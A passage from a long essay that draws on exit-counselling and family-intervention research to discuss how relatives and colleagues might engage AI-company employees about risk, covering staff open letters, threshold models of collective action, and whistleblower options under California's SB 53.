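Michael Langone, a psychologist, and the exit counsellors Carol Giambalvo and David Clark helped define the voluntary method. Giambalvo wrote in 1992 that most exit counsellors "focus on sharing information rather than changing behavior" (reprinted in ICSA Today, 2019). Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church, put more weight on psychology. His Strategic Interaction Approach addresses the whole family's relationships as well as the member's fears, identity and doubts. Counsellors were still arguing about the two approaches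 at conferences in 2000 and 2001.

### What happens in an intervention

A parent or spouse usually makes the first call. The counsellor asks how the member has changed since joining, because interfering in an adult's life is justified only by evidence of harm, and a responsible counsellor declines without it. Giambalvo would turn away parents whose real complaint was that their son planned to marry a fellow member of another race, or no longer attended the family's church. Langone (1985), in *Cult Involvement*, also put ethics and gathering reliable information among the first things for parents to consider.

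If the case goes ahead, the family spends two or three days preparing. Relatives learn what the group teaches and practise talking about it without starting a fight, while the counsellors watch how they behave under pressure and decide who should take part.

Someone then has to get the member's agreement. In the simplest case, the member knows who the counsellor is and agrees to a meeting. Sometimes the family tells the member about the meeting only shortly before the counsellors arrive. A counsellor may also pretend to meet the member by chance at a social event and steer the conversation towards the group. The member can leave any of these meetings, which is the main difference from deprogramming. But a member who doesn't know that a new acquaintance is a counsellor hasn't agreed to counselling.

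The discussion can take three or four days. The team brings books, videos and internal documents, and often a former member who can answer detailed questions and whose ordinary life is evidence that people can live normally after leaving. Members tend to be defensive at first, but later they may ask questions and mention doubts about recruiting or fundraising that they couldn't raise inside the group. Being away from other members makes this easier, since nobody present will report or reproach them.

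Some people who decide to leave the group spend another one to three weeks at a residential centre. They may have lost their friends, home and daily routine at once, and Giambalvo thinks it may be unethical to begin an intervention if nobody has arranged support for afterwards. Members who decide to stay go back to the group, and the counsellors are supposed to respect their decision.

Giambalvo says exit counselling is meant to help people make an informed choice, whether or not they leave the group, but the families paying for it usually want them to leave. Around 2002 a counsellor typically charged between $500 and $750 a day, and one specialist asked for $5,000. Two evangelical critics of abusive groups, William Alnor and Ronald Enroth, complained in 1992 that only a few of about 15 leading exit counsellors seemed to act with integrity. Some practitioners later adopted a code of ethics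 that barred them from working with anyone who used unlawful restraint.

### How little anyone has measured

Kent and Szimhart admit that researchers have only the vaguest idea of what makes an intervention succeed. For what may be the only academic study of a deprogramming, Steve Dubrow-Eichel observed a five-day attempt to persuade a Hare Krishna member to leave the group. He was surprised by how little confrontation there was after a brief use of force at the start. The attempt succeeded, but one case can't show how often the method works.

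Early supporters of deprogramming relied on a survey of more than 400 former members by Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman. People who had been deprogrammed said they recovered in 14 months on average, compared with 24 months for the others. But 71 per cent of that sample had been deprogrammed. In a later survey by Langone of 301 former members from a wider range of groups, only 13 per cent had been deprogrammed, and 60 per cent had left without any intervention. Results like these depend heavily on which former members the researchers reach.

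Langone's 1982 survey of parents had a similarly narrow sample. He printed a questionnaire in a newspaper read mostly by people worried about cults, and 94 parents replied. Of the 62 children whom deprogrammers had held by force, 23 went back to their groups, at least for a time, and 6 of those later left on their own. Combining this with other reports, Langone estimated that between a quarter and a third of forced deprogrammings ended in a return. He warned that deprogramming might not have caused the successes, since some members were probably about to leave anyway.

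Success rates for voluntary exit counselling can overstate its effect, because some members would have left anyway. Suppose 100 families hire an exit counsellor and 60 of the members leave their groups within a year. If 40 would have left without help, counselling accounts for only 20 of the departures. Families may also call a counsellor when they notice a member wavering, which would inflate the success rate further.

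Most people who encountered the Unification Church never needed rescuing from it. Of those who attended its two-day workshops, the sociologist Eileen Barker found that about 10 per cent joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later, according to The Spectator (1984). A passage quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* instead gives under 25 per cent joining for more than a week and 5 per cent remaining full-time members after one year.

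*Psychological induction into the large-group* followed guests through a 21-day series of the church's workshops. After the first two days 71 per cent dropped out, and 9 per cent eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than those who dropped out late, but they accepted the church's beliefs no more strongly and felt no closer to the group. This is a correlation from one church, but it suggests that a friend who stays in touch may matter even if the friend's arguments don't persuade.

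The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left controversial religious groups on their own. About two-thirds said they felt wiser for the experience, and fewer than one in ten felt duped or brainwashed. Some had left after forming close relationships that competed with the group or after seeing leaders break their own rules. Some parents in Langone's survey gave similar explanations, including broken promises and dull work. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo also described losing faith in OpenAI's leaders, but so do people who leave ordinary companies, so the resemblance doesn't make OpenAI a sect.

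Leaving usually takes time. For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a former nun, interviewed 185 people who had left an important role, including former nuns, former doctors and divorced people. They typically began with doubts, looked at alternatives, reached a turning point and then had to work out who they were without the role. Other people's responses to their first doubts could speed up the process or stop it. However, the interviewees were relying on memory, and the study did not include people who had doubts but happily stayed.

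Research on violent extremists has produced comparable advice. Andrew Silke and colleagues (2021) systematically reviewed recent studies of how people leave extremist movements and concluded that relatives, programme staff and disillusionment can all help, especially if the person trusts those offering help, sees a real opportunity to leave and feels safe taking it. Most of this research consists of interviews and case studies without a comparison group, so it can't show how many people a programme caused to leave.

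### The dispute over brainwashing

Deprogrammers justified holding an adult captive and arguing with them by saying that the group had already taken away the person's ability to choose. They borrowed the idea of brainwashing from research on prisoners of war in Korea and re-education in communist China, where captors really did control people by force.

In *The Fact Pattern behind the Deprogramming Controversy*, Dick Anthony objected that this left out the converts' own motives. He proposed voluntary counselling that would examine both the religion and a member's reasons for joining it. *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* reported that psychiatric interviews and tests of 50 current and former members found no mental illness in the legal sense. That was evidence against the court orders, though a sane person can still be deceived.

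The American Psychological Association (APA) set up a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion, led by the psychologist Margaret Singer, who believed that cults used systematic mind control. In May 1987 the APA board overseeing it rejected the task force's report for lacking "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary for APA imprimatur". The board did not rule on whether the brainwashing theory was true, and said it did not have enough information to take a position. Critics sometimes cite the decision as proof that the theory is false.

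Barker's figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the recruitment technique was irresistible, because most people who attended the workshops did not join. But a method that recruits only 4 people in 100 may still have misled those 4. Some groups used front organisations to hide who they were, and cut recruits off from outsiders once they had joined. If deception is the problem, the remedy is to tell people what the group hid from them, which doesn't require assuming that they have lost the ability to think.

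### A better-tested method

Families of people who drink too much face a similar difficulty, and researchers have studied their options much more carefully. William Miller, Robert Meyers and Scott Tonigan (1999) recruited 130 relatives and friends of problem drinkers who refused treatment. They randomly assigned each one to a counselling method, with about 12 hours planned for each person, and recorded how many of the drinkers entered treatment.

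| Method | What the relative learns to do | Drinkers who entered treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT) | Make sober time more rewarding, stop cushioning the effects of drinking, and offer treatment when the drinker seems ready | 64% |
| Johnson Institute intervention | Gather the family and confront the drinker at a planned meeting | 30% |
| Al-Anon | Join a support group and accept that they cannot control the drinking | 13% |

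The comparison is a little unfair to Al-Anon, which aims to help the relatives, not to get the drinker into treatment. The relatives' lives improved by similar amounts under all three methods. The Johnson method did badly partly because most families who prepared for the confrontation never went through with it. Exit counsellors often compare their work to this kind of planned family meeting, so the trial gives them a reason to be wary of surprise confrontations.

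CRAFT, which draws partly on motivational interviewing, took an average of four to five sessions to get a drinker into treatment, according to *The Community-Reinforcement Approach*. Later results varied. *Community reinforcement and family training (CRAFT)* lists eight controlled trials, and the American ones found that CRAFT worked two to three times as well as the alternatives. *‘Before, we ended up in conflicts, now we can provide support’* reports treatment entry rates from about 20 to 86 per cent.

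In a trial at 18 ordinary Danish clinics, the rate after three months was 29 per cent among relatives who had individual or group sessions. *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats* notes that only 60 per cent of all relatives answered the follow-up, so the true rate could be quite different.

The same Danish data bear on whether a relative should be open about getting help. In *Potential factors affecting the impact of community reinforcement and family training*, the odds that a drinker entered treatment were 2.29 times as high if the drinker knew that the relative was taking part. If a drinker who didn't know had a 20 per cent chance of entering treatment, one who knew would have about a 36 per cent chance. Openness might not be the cause, because relatives who felt able to be open may have had better relationships to begin with, but the result does not support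 the idea that secrecy helps.

Success is harder to define for attempts to change someone's mind about AI. Researchers can reasonably count it as a success when a heavy drinker starts treatment, but they couldn't do the same for every resignation from an AI company, because the person who resigns might have been doing useful safety work or might have been right about the risk all along.

### What might help someone at an AI developer

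Nobody appears to have published a study of exit counselling with employees of an AI developer, so their friends and families can apply its lessons only by analogy. Suppose Nadia thinks her brother Sam, who works on pretraining at a frontier developer, is helping to build something dangerous. They argued about it at New Year and haven't mentioned his job since.

Nadia should start with a sincere effort to repair the relationship. If she is warm only when Sam criticises his employer, she is using affection to get him to agree with her. In CRAFT, relatives reward sober behaviour. That makes sense for drinking, but rewarding Sam for taking one side of an argument would only teach him what to say in front of her.

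When Nadia and Sam are on good terms again, she can tell Sam plainly what she wants: "I'm still worried about your work, and I'd like to hear how you see it. Tell me if you'd rather not." Sam then knows the purpose of the conversation and can decline it. Nadia doesn't need to arrange for Sam to meet a critic of the company at a party and make it look accidental.

An exit counsellor usually arrives knowing things about the group that the member doesn't, but Sam knows far more about the models than Nadia does. She could still find a former colleague of his who is willing to explain, within the limits of confidentiality, why they left. Sam might then suggest that she meet someone who left, saw how other companies work and came back.

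If Sam admits that some recent test results bothered him, Nadia will be tempted to ask why he is still there. He would then have to defend staying, and they would repeat their New Year argument. If she asks "What bothered you about them?" instead, he can finish the thought. He may conclude that the results are serious, or realise as he explains them that a colleague has already fixed the problem.

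She can also help him work out whether he could afford to leave. If Sam has $120,000 in savings and his household spends $10,000 a month, he could go a year without pay. If his visa depends on his job, he should talk to an immigration lawyer in advance. None of this means he should resign, but someone who knows he could manage without the job has less to fear from objecting at work.

Of these suggestions, keeping the relationship has the most evidence. That evidence comes from the study of workshop guests and the CRAFT trials, which involved very different situations. The other suggestions are closer to good manners and common sense. They would be just as useful if Sam were the worried one and Nadia thought his fears were making him miserable for no good reason.

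### Where the comparison breaks down

Some religious groups kept critical information from their members, so exit counsellors bring a large collection of it. Employees of AI developers can easily read their industry's critics, some of whom, such as Hubinger and Marks, work at AI developers themselves. Another article about the dangers is unlikely to give most employees information they couldn't already find.

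Employees more often lack information held inside the company, such as another team's test results or an executive's reasons for a launch date, which a relative can't supply. The closest parallel to a group hiding its critics was OpenAI's old non-disparagement agreement. Ending such agreements probably does more to help employees make informed choices than any counsellor could.

Exit counsellors also justify their work by the harm a group does to its members. Many AI employees are healthy, well paid and close to their families. If their work is dangerous, the danger is mostly to other people, so a family meeting about what the job has done to Sam would not address it. Nadia has to make an argument about the technology, and Sam is entitled to answer it.

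The biggest mistake would be to treat Sam's disagreement as a symptom. Suppose Nadia believes his company has taken over his thinking. If he comes to agree with her, she will say he has recovered, and if he doesn't, she will say the company's hold on him is strong. Nothing he could say would count as evidence that he is right. His manager could dismiss a worried engineer in the same way, by blaming the engineer's fears on friends in the AI safety community.

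Once people accept that strange beliefs are a sign of mind control, they can easily decide that any belief they find strange enough must be a sign of it. Deprogrammers made this mistake. In 1980, parents paid deprogrammers $27,000 to seize their 35-year-old daughter, a San Francisco teacher, because of her political campaigning, but she kept her views.

Social pressure and money can still distort what employees believe, which is a reason to test their claims as Ruth and Imran did. Nadia's claims need the same testing if all her friends think AI companies are evil.

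### Telling employees to quit

Some critics appeal to employees in public instead of talking to them privately. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post on an online forum, asked staff at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies to resign. It told them they were smart enough to see through the industry's "self-deceit" and that their consciences would not forgive them if they stayed. It included a resignation email to copy and offered to help anyone who quit find another job.

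The replies were mostly about whether this was wise. One commenter, who thought it more likely than not that AI would kill everyone, still advised worried staff to stay. The commenter argued that their replacements would probably be almost as skilled and care less about the danger, and that those who stayed could press for a pause when it might succeed. The post's author suggested a strike or a union instead.

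Another commenter pointed out that people rarely respond well when a stranger tells them they secretly agree and are lying to themselves. A Christian who said this to an atheist, or an atheist to a Christian, would be irritating and quite possibly wrong. Saying it to an employee is a milder form of the brainwashing argument, because it explains the employee's disagreement without answering it. Offering a job is more promising, since it removes an obstacle for someone who already wants to leave.

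Nobody in the discussion reported resigning because of the post. An employee might have read it and quietly left, but it would be hard to show that they would have stayed without it.

Other critics have protested at the companies' offices. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco that lasted about a month, and two other activists held shorter ones outside Google DeepMind in London. They wanted the companies to stop racing to build more powerful AI. Neither company stopped, but some employees may still have changed their views. There seems to be no survey of staff at either office from before and after the protests.

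Research on how the public reacts to protest offers some hints. In experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020), people who read about extreme tactics, such as blocking a road or damaging property, identified less with the protesters and supported their cause less. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that a movement's radical wing can also make its moderate wing more popular by comparison. An executive who has just passed a hunger striker might therefore find an engineer's request for two more weeks of testing more reasonable, or might instead see the engineer and the striker as the same.

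The participants in those experiments were members of the public with no job at stake, and employees may react more defensively to a protest aimed at them. Protests can also affect a company without changing anyone's view of AI, for instance by making recruitment harder, as Wiblin hopes. To find out whether they are persuading employees, campaigners would have to ask them, including those who found the protest annoying.

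## How employees act together

Employees can pressure a developer in a way that outside protesters can't, because the company needs their work. An executive can easily overrule one engineer who objects to a launch. If thirty object together, the executive has to consider who would run the next launch if they quit. But each of the thirty has to decide to join, and most people would rather not go first.

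### From one signature to a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes each person in a group as having a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. The threshold depends on what the person stands to gain and lose. The paper mostly discusses riots, but Granovetter thought the idea also applied to strikes, and he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. At an AI company, a researcher whose visa depends on the job probably has a higher threshold than a colleague who has already sold enough shares to retire.

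Suppose 100 employees are considering signing an open letter, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must sign before they will. One employee has a threshold of 0 and would sign alone, another has a threshold of 1, a third has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first employee signs, which is enough for the second, and their two signatures are enough for the third. Eventually all 100 sign.

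If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two names, so the letter gets only one signature.

The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and the two groups hold practically the same opinions. Yet a newspaper would report a staff revolt at one company and one unhappy employee at the other. Granovetter warned that what a group does is a poor guide to what its members want.

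The letter keeps spreading only if, at every count of signatures, at least one person who hasn't signed is willing to. In the second group, it stops after one signature because nobody else is willing to sign at that point. In an extreme case, a group of 100 people would each sign as soon as one other person did, but nobody signs because nobody is willing to go first.

Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About 6 people in 100 act if the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12.2, but nearly everyone does if it is 12.3, because the wider spread includes a few more people who are willing to act early. A company can therefore go from quiet to uproar within a month although hardly anyone has changed their mind. One respected scientist's shares vesting might be enough to start it.

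Macy and Evtushenko (2020) note in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that Granovetter did not test the model on real crowds. They also questioned its assumption that people know their threshold exactly and will wait indefinitely until enough others have acted. When they gave simulated people a small chance of acting too early or too late, groups that would have stalled often got going. In the second company, for example, someone with a threshold of 2 might sign after seeing one name because they had just come out of an infuriating meeting. But employees often know only what their own team is doing, and a letter can stall in one building because nobody there has heard about the signatures in another.

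### Holding signatures back

An organiser can overcome a gap in the thresholds by collecting names privately and promising to publish them only if enough people sign. Suppose the minimum is three names. In the company where the letter stalled, the first person signs as before. The two people with a threshold of 2 can now sign too, because each knows that the letter will be published only if at least two others sign. After the organiser publishes the letter with three names, the person with a threshold of 3 joins, and eventually all 100 sign. A minimum of two would have failed, because only the first person would sign with just one other.

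Setting the number too high is also a mistake. Suppose 40 employees would each sign alongside at least 10 others, and the remaining 60 would never sign. Nobody would sign an open sheet. Any set number from 11 to 40 would produce 40 signatures, but 41 would produce none, and the 40 employees might never find out how close they came. An anonymous poll beforehand would help the organiser choose the number.

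Employees who agree to sign a letter have to trust its organiser, because if the letter fails, a vindictive manager could use the list of willing signatories to retaliate. The letter is safest if it contains nothing confidential, so that employees can discuss it without breaking the company's rules on sensitive information.

Employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Employees had passed it around before the launch, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, and this seems to have helped. The statement had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, so an employee who first heard of it that day could join many others instead of being among the first to sign. The organisers do not appear to have said whether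 any early signatures were conditional.

John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote in a comment that it helped establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. After many private conversations, each employee may still be unsure whether anyone else will act, but they can all learn this at once from a public list of signers.

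### Five letters

AI companies' staff have written several prominent letters since 2018, and they wanted quite different things.

| Letter | Demand | Signers | Company response | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff on Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel a Pentagon contract and never build warfare technology | About 4,000 | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out AI weapons | Google removed its weapons pledge in 2025 |
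| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | Bring back Sam Altman and replace the board | More than 700 of about 770 | Altman returned within days and most directors left | A board that has supported Altman |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | Four principles protecting people who speak about risks | 13 | OpenAI welcomed debate and pointed to its hotline | Hard to separate from earlier reforms and later laws |
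| "We Will Not Be Divided", early 2026 | Refuse Pentagon demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Several hundred at Google and OpenAI | OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal, then tightened the wording | Unclear |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US support for tools that could slow AI development | 1,134 at launch, later more than 1,300 | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | Too early to judge |

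Project Maven is the most useful case for employees who disagree with their leaders, because Google's executives had wanted the work. The Pentagon was using Google's AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. Days later it published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons. (The same year, staff also protested against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China.)

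The staff won less than they had asked for, and later lost part of it. Google said from the start that it would keep working with the military in other areas, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI as global competition grew. It could do this alone because the pledge was a company policy that employees had never been given a say in changing.

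The OpenAI letter of November 2023 shows how much power staff have when nearly all of them can leave at once. The board fired Altman on a Friday. By Monday, about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, and within about a day the number passed 700. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. That promise would have made almost everyone more willing to sign, because they no longer had to fear being out of work.

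Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to fire Altman, signed too. His signature is a reason not to assume that all 700 signers held the same opinion. Some employees no doubt admired Altman. Platformer pointed out that they also had equity that could be worth millions of dollars if the company had the commercial prospects of a conventional start-up. And once nine in ten colleagues have signed, people notice who hasn't. The staff were not the only ones who brought Altman back. VentureBeat reported that investors, including Microsoft, also wanted him to return.

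It was the most successful of the five staff letters, and it led to the removal of directors who were focused on AI safety. Employees gain power by acting together, and they can use it to push for more caution or less.

"A Right to Warn" had almost none of that power. Eight of its 13 signers had already left their companies, so they could speak more freely but could no longer threaten to resign. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, had signed the company's non-disparagement agreement when he left. He told TIME that he might lose access to equity worth millions of dollars for speaking out, although OpenAI had said it would not enforce the agreement.

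The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not ban or punish criticism about risks, including by interfering with equity that people had already earned.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let employees raise such concerns in public or with those same bodies, as long as trade secrets were protected.
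4. They would not retaliate against someone who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

OpenAI opened its hotline in April and abandoned its non-disparagement terms in May, so the letter's publication on 4 June can't have caused either change. California's SB 53 later required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting certain dangers, but many other people had been pressing for such rules. The letter's clearest achievement may have been to give lawmakers and later insiders a short list of things to ask for.

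The staff letter "We Will Not Be Divided" came out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In the letter, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own leaders to refuse the same uses. Altman said he shared Anthropic's limits, but OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Within days, after criticism from staff and the public, OpenAI added firmer wording on domestic surveillance. The letter was only one of several pressures on the company, so how much it contributed to the change is uncertain.

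### What the successful letters had

Three things might explain why some letters achieved more than others: staff who were hard to replace, a demand with a clear yes-or-no answer, and leaders who already agreed. Five cases are too few to separate their effects, especially as the 2023 OpenAI letter had all three. The staff could leave together, Altman's return was a yes-or-no question, and most of the company's executives supported them.

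The Project Maven protest suggests that employees can win without their leaders' agreement if the company needs them and their demand is small and specific. Google was competing fiercely for AI researchers, and the employees asked it to give up one contract, which was small by Google's standards. Giving up the contract hurt Google less than a long dispute with people its rivals wanted to hire would have. If the same employees had asked Google to leave cloud computing, they would almost certainly have failed.

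The number of signatures is a poor measure of how hard the signers would be to replace. If all five people who could run the full bioweapons test told the executive that they would not vouch for the short one, the company would have nobody else to ask before the launch. Five hundred signatures from the sales department would embarrass the company, but it could still launch.

"Pacing the Frontier" had the support of many employees and their leaders, but its demand was much looser. It asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet and set no date, so a government could claim to have met the request by doing very little.

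The loose wording helped attract signatures. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises the organisers for separating preparation from action, for writing about "pacing" instead of a pause, and for not spelling out how bad things might get. People who disagreed about all three could therefore sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to slow the race to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The list of signatures doesn't show such differences, so an organiser who softens the text to gain names learns less about what the signers would support next.

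The signers were also a small part of the workforce. Zvi quotes Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures on the evening of the launch by each company's LinkedIn headcount and found that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. LinkedIn headcounts are rough, and the last figure may mix DeepMind with the rest of Google. Still, OpenAI could have replaced 3 per cent of its staff far more easily than the 90 per cent who threatened to leave in 2023, and nobody who signed "Pacing the Frontier" threatened to leave.

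An unusual number of senior people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An Anthropic employee takes little risk by signing alongside the chief executive. That helps explain how the movement grew from 13 signers to more than 1,100 in two years. It also means that the 1,100 have not shown they would sign something their leaders opposed.

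### When a company says it agrees

Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI's advance "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), which helps explain the company's reaction.

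These endorsements did not commit either company to change anything. Wright (2026) observes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that both have since continued to train more powerful models. He thinks profit has so far outweighed any large effort to slow down. He may be right, but the petition never asked the companies to stop training, so they have not broken a promise by continuing.

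An executive can also sincerely want every company to slow down and still refuse to go first. The companies are then in the same position as the employees with high thresholds. One might slow down if two rivals did, but each rival is waiting for somebody else. A conditional agreement could help them as it helps people signing a letter, but each company would need a way to check that the others had slowed down. Training runs inside private data centres are hard to verify, unlike signatures, which helps explain why the petition asks for technical tools.

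It is fairer to judge a company by what it can do without its rivals. It can let outsiders inspect its work, publish how fast its models are improving, and stop lobbying against rules it claims to want.

The record on these is mixed. OpenAI signed its agreements with embedded assessors, but with the limits on talking to staff described earlier. By December 2026 it had also published its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and proposed the measure as a way to track progress across the industry. Amodei published a second essay on pacing, which listed steps Anthropic had taken alone (Zvi's *AI #197*). The petition may have encouraged these small but real changes in conduct, but so may the attack on Hugging Face and the public resignations that followed.

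Critics see the widest gap between what AI developers say and what they do in their lobbying. Axios reported in September that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits. Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating a draft federal bill. According to Wiblin, only the Commerce Secretary could have requested an order under the bill to halt a model's training, a single court in Washington would have had to agree that the danger was imminent, and the order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from requiring developers to publish safety plans.

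Wiblin can see why Anthropic did not want to give wide powers to an administration that had been hostile to it, but he thinks the company could have let state attorneys general go to the same court. Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

Wiblin urged Anthropic's staff to object. They could demand that Anthropic add state attorneys general to the draft, which would be as specific as the demand over Maven. Anthropic could do that without waiting for OpenAI or China, and everyone could see whether it had. If Anthropic refused, employees would learn more about its position than they did from its endorsement of the petition.

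### Whether going public damages trust

Not all safety-minded employees think open letters help. When "A Right to Warn" appeared, Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, argued that safety work depends on colleagues knowing that what they say in confidence will stay private. He called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation", TIME reported.

He had a point, because safety testers need other teams to show them unfinished models, embarrassing failures and security weaknesses. If those teams expect to read about the failures in a newspaper, they may stop sharing them. Testers will then miss dangers, and the public won't hear about those dangers either. This would harm the work of every safety researcher, including those who had never spoken to a journalist.

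The letter's signers accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They also agreed that once there was an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

The other part of the reply was that Achiam's argument works only if the company's leaders deserve trust. Saunders told TIME that Altman was uncomfortable with oversight and felt he had to sit on every group that might provide it, including the board and its safety committee. OpenAI's new directors disagreed and said they had found Altman forthcoming.

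Both sides wanted to protect secrets and preferred an internal process that worked, but they disagreed about what an employee may do when it doesn't. The letter's fourth principle, which covers making confidential information public, would put the most strain on trust between colleagues. A letter that discloses nothing strains that trust much less. Achiam signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later, though he wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

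Employees also have to trust the company, as the dismissals of October 2026 showed. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers of "breaking the trust essential to our work" (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Korbak and colleagues replied that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. They ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan staff had used in November 2023 to support Altman.

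According to their letter, one of the three, Jasmine Wang, coined the term "pacing", and 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition. OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to the petition, which its chief scientist also signed. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the company said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

Wang urged her former colleagues to take a stand, and warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. The two messages may have opposite effects. Some employees could be angry enough about the dismissals to sign the next letter early. Others, if they believe the warning, will want to see more signatures before adding their own than they would have needed in September.

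## When to report outside the company or leave

If colleagues won't join in, or a letter changes nothing, an employee has to decide alone what to do next. Suppose the executive refuses the engineer's request, Compliance closes its review, and the company releases the model to everyone on 11 March 2027 without the biologists' exercise. The engineer can take the concern to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist, resign quietly or publicly, or stay and keep trying.

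The engineer should first reread the refusal. If it includes answers to the 3 remaining problems, going outside the company would mostly mean asking someone else to judge the same dispute. If nobody has addressed those problems, an outsider may be the only person who will.

| Choice | What it can change | What it costs | What cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | It can demand records, sue or seek a fine | Months of waiting, and a risk of retaliation | The regulator now decides what happens to the information |
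| Legislator | Hearings, public questions and new laws | Weaker legal protection, and the issue may become partisan | Public testimony stays on the record |
| Journalist | Public pressure within days | Possible dismissal or a lawsuit over confidentiality | Nobody can recall a published secret or hide an exposed source |
| Quiet exit | The company loses one person's work | Salary, unvested shares and access | The person may sign away the right to speak |
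| Public exit | What colleagues, voters and legislators pay attention to | The same, plus privacy and perhaps future jobs | Former colleagues may never confide in the person again |
| Staying | Later decisions, including small ones that outsiders never see | Time, peace of mind and a risk of retaliation | Work already done on the model |

An employee can combine these choices, but the order matters. Someone who reports to a regulator in confidence can still resign or speak to a journalist later, but someone who goes to a journalist first may be dismissed for breaking confidentiality, and so lose their access and any say in what the company does. It usually makes sense to start with the choice that leaves the most others open, unless the danger is so close that a regulator couldn't act in time.

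The engineer should also leave out dangerous details. To explain that the company dropped an exercise with biologists, a reporter doesn't need to know what the biologists would have asked the model.

### What California protects

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has protected some AI employees since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI transparency rules. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger or breach is real. To qualify, the report must go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or state legislators.

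A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A July 2026 copy of the labour code on FindLaw has the same wording. The engineer, who tests models for help with weapons, almost certainly qualifies. Sam probably doesn't, because he works on pretraining, though people in his job may be the first to notice a model behaving oddly. The definition doesn't mention contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments to the bill for narrowing who is eligible.

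A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes cases where a chatbot harms many vulnerable users one at a time. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which rules out many concerns about military use.

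Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. They must send each person who reports a concern a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken, and share the reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except any who are accused. If the engineer had used this channel on 1 March, the first update could have arrived three weeks after the launch. AIWI noted that OpenAI's January 2026 policy doesn't explicitly promise the monthly updates or quarterly reports, though the company may provide them anyway.

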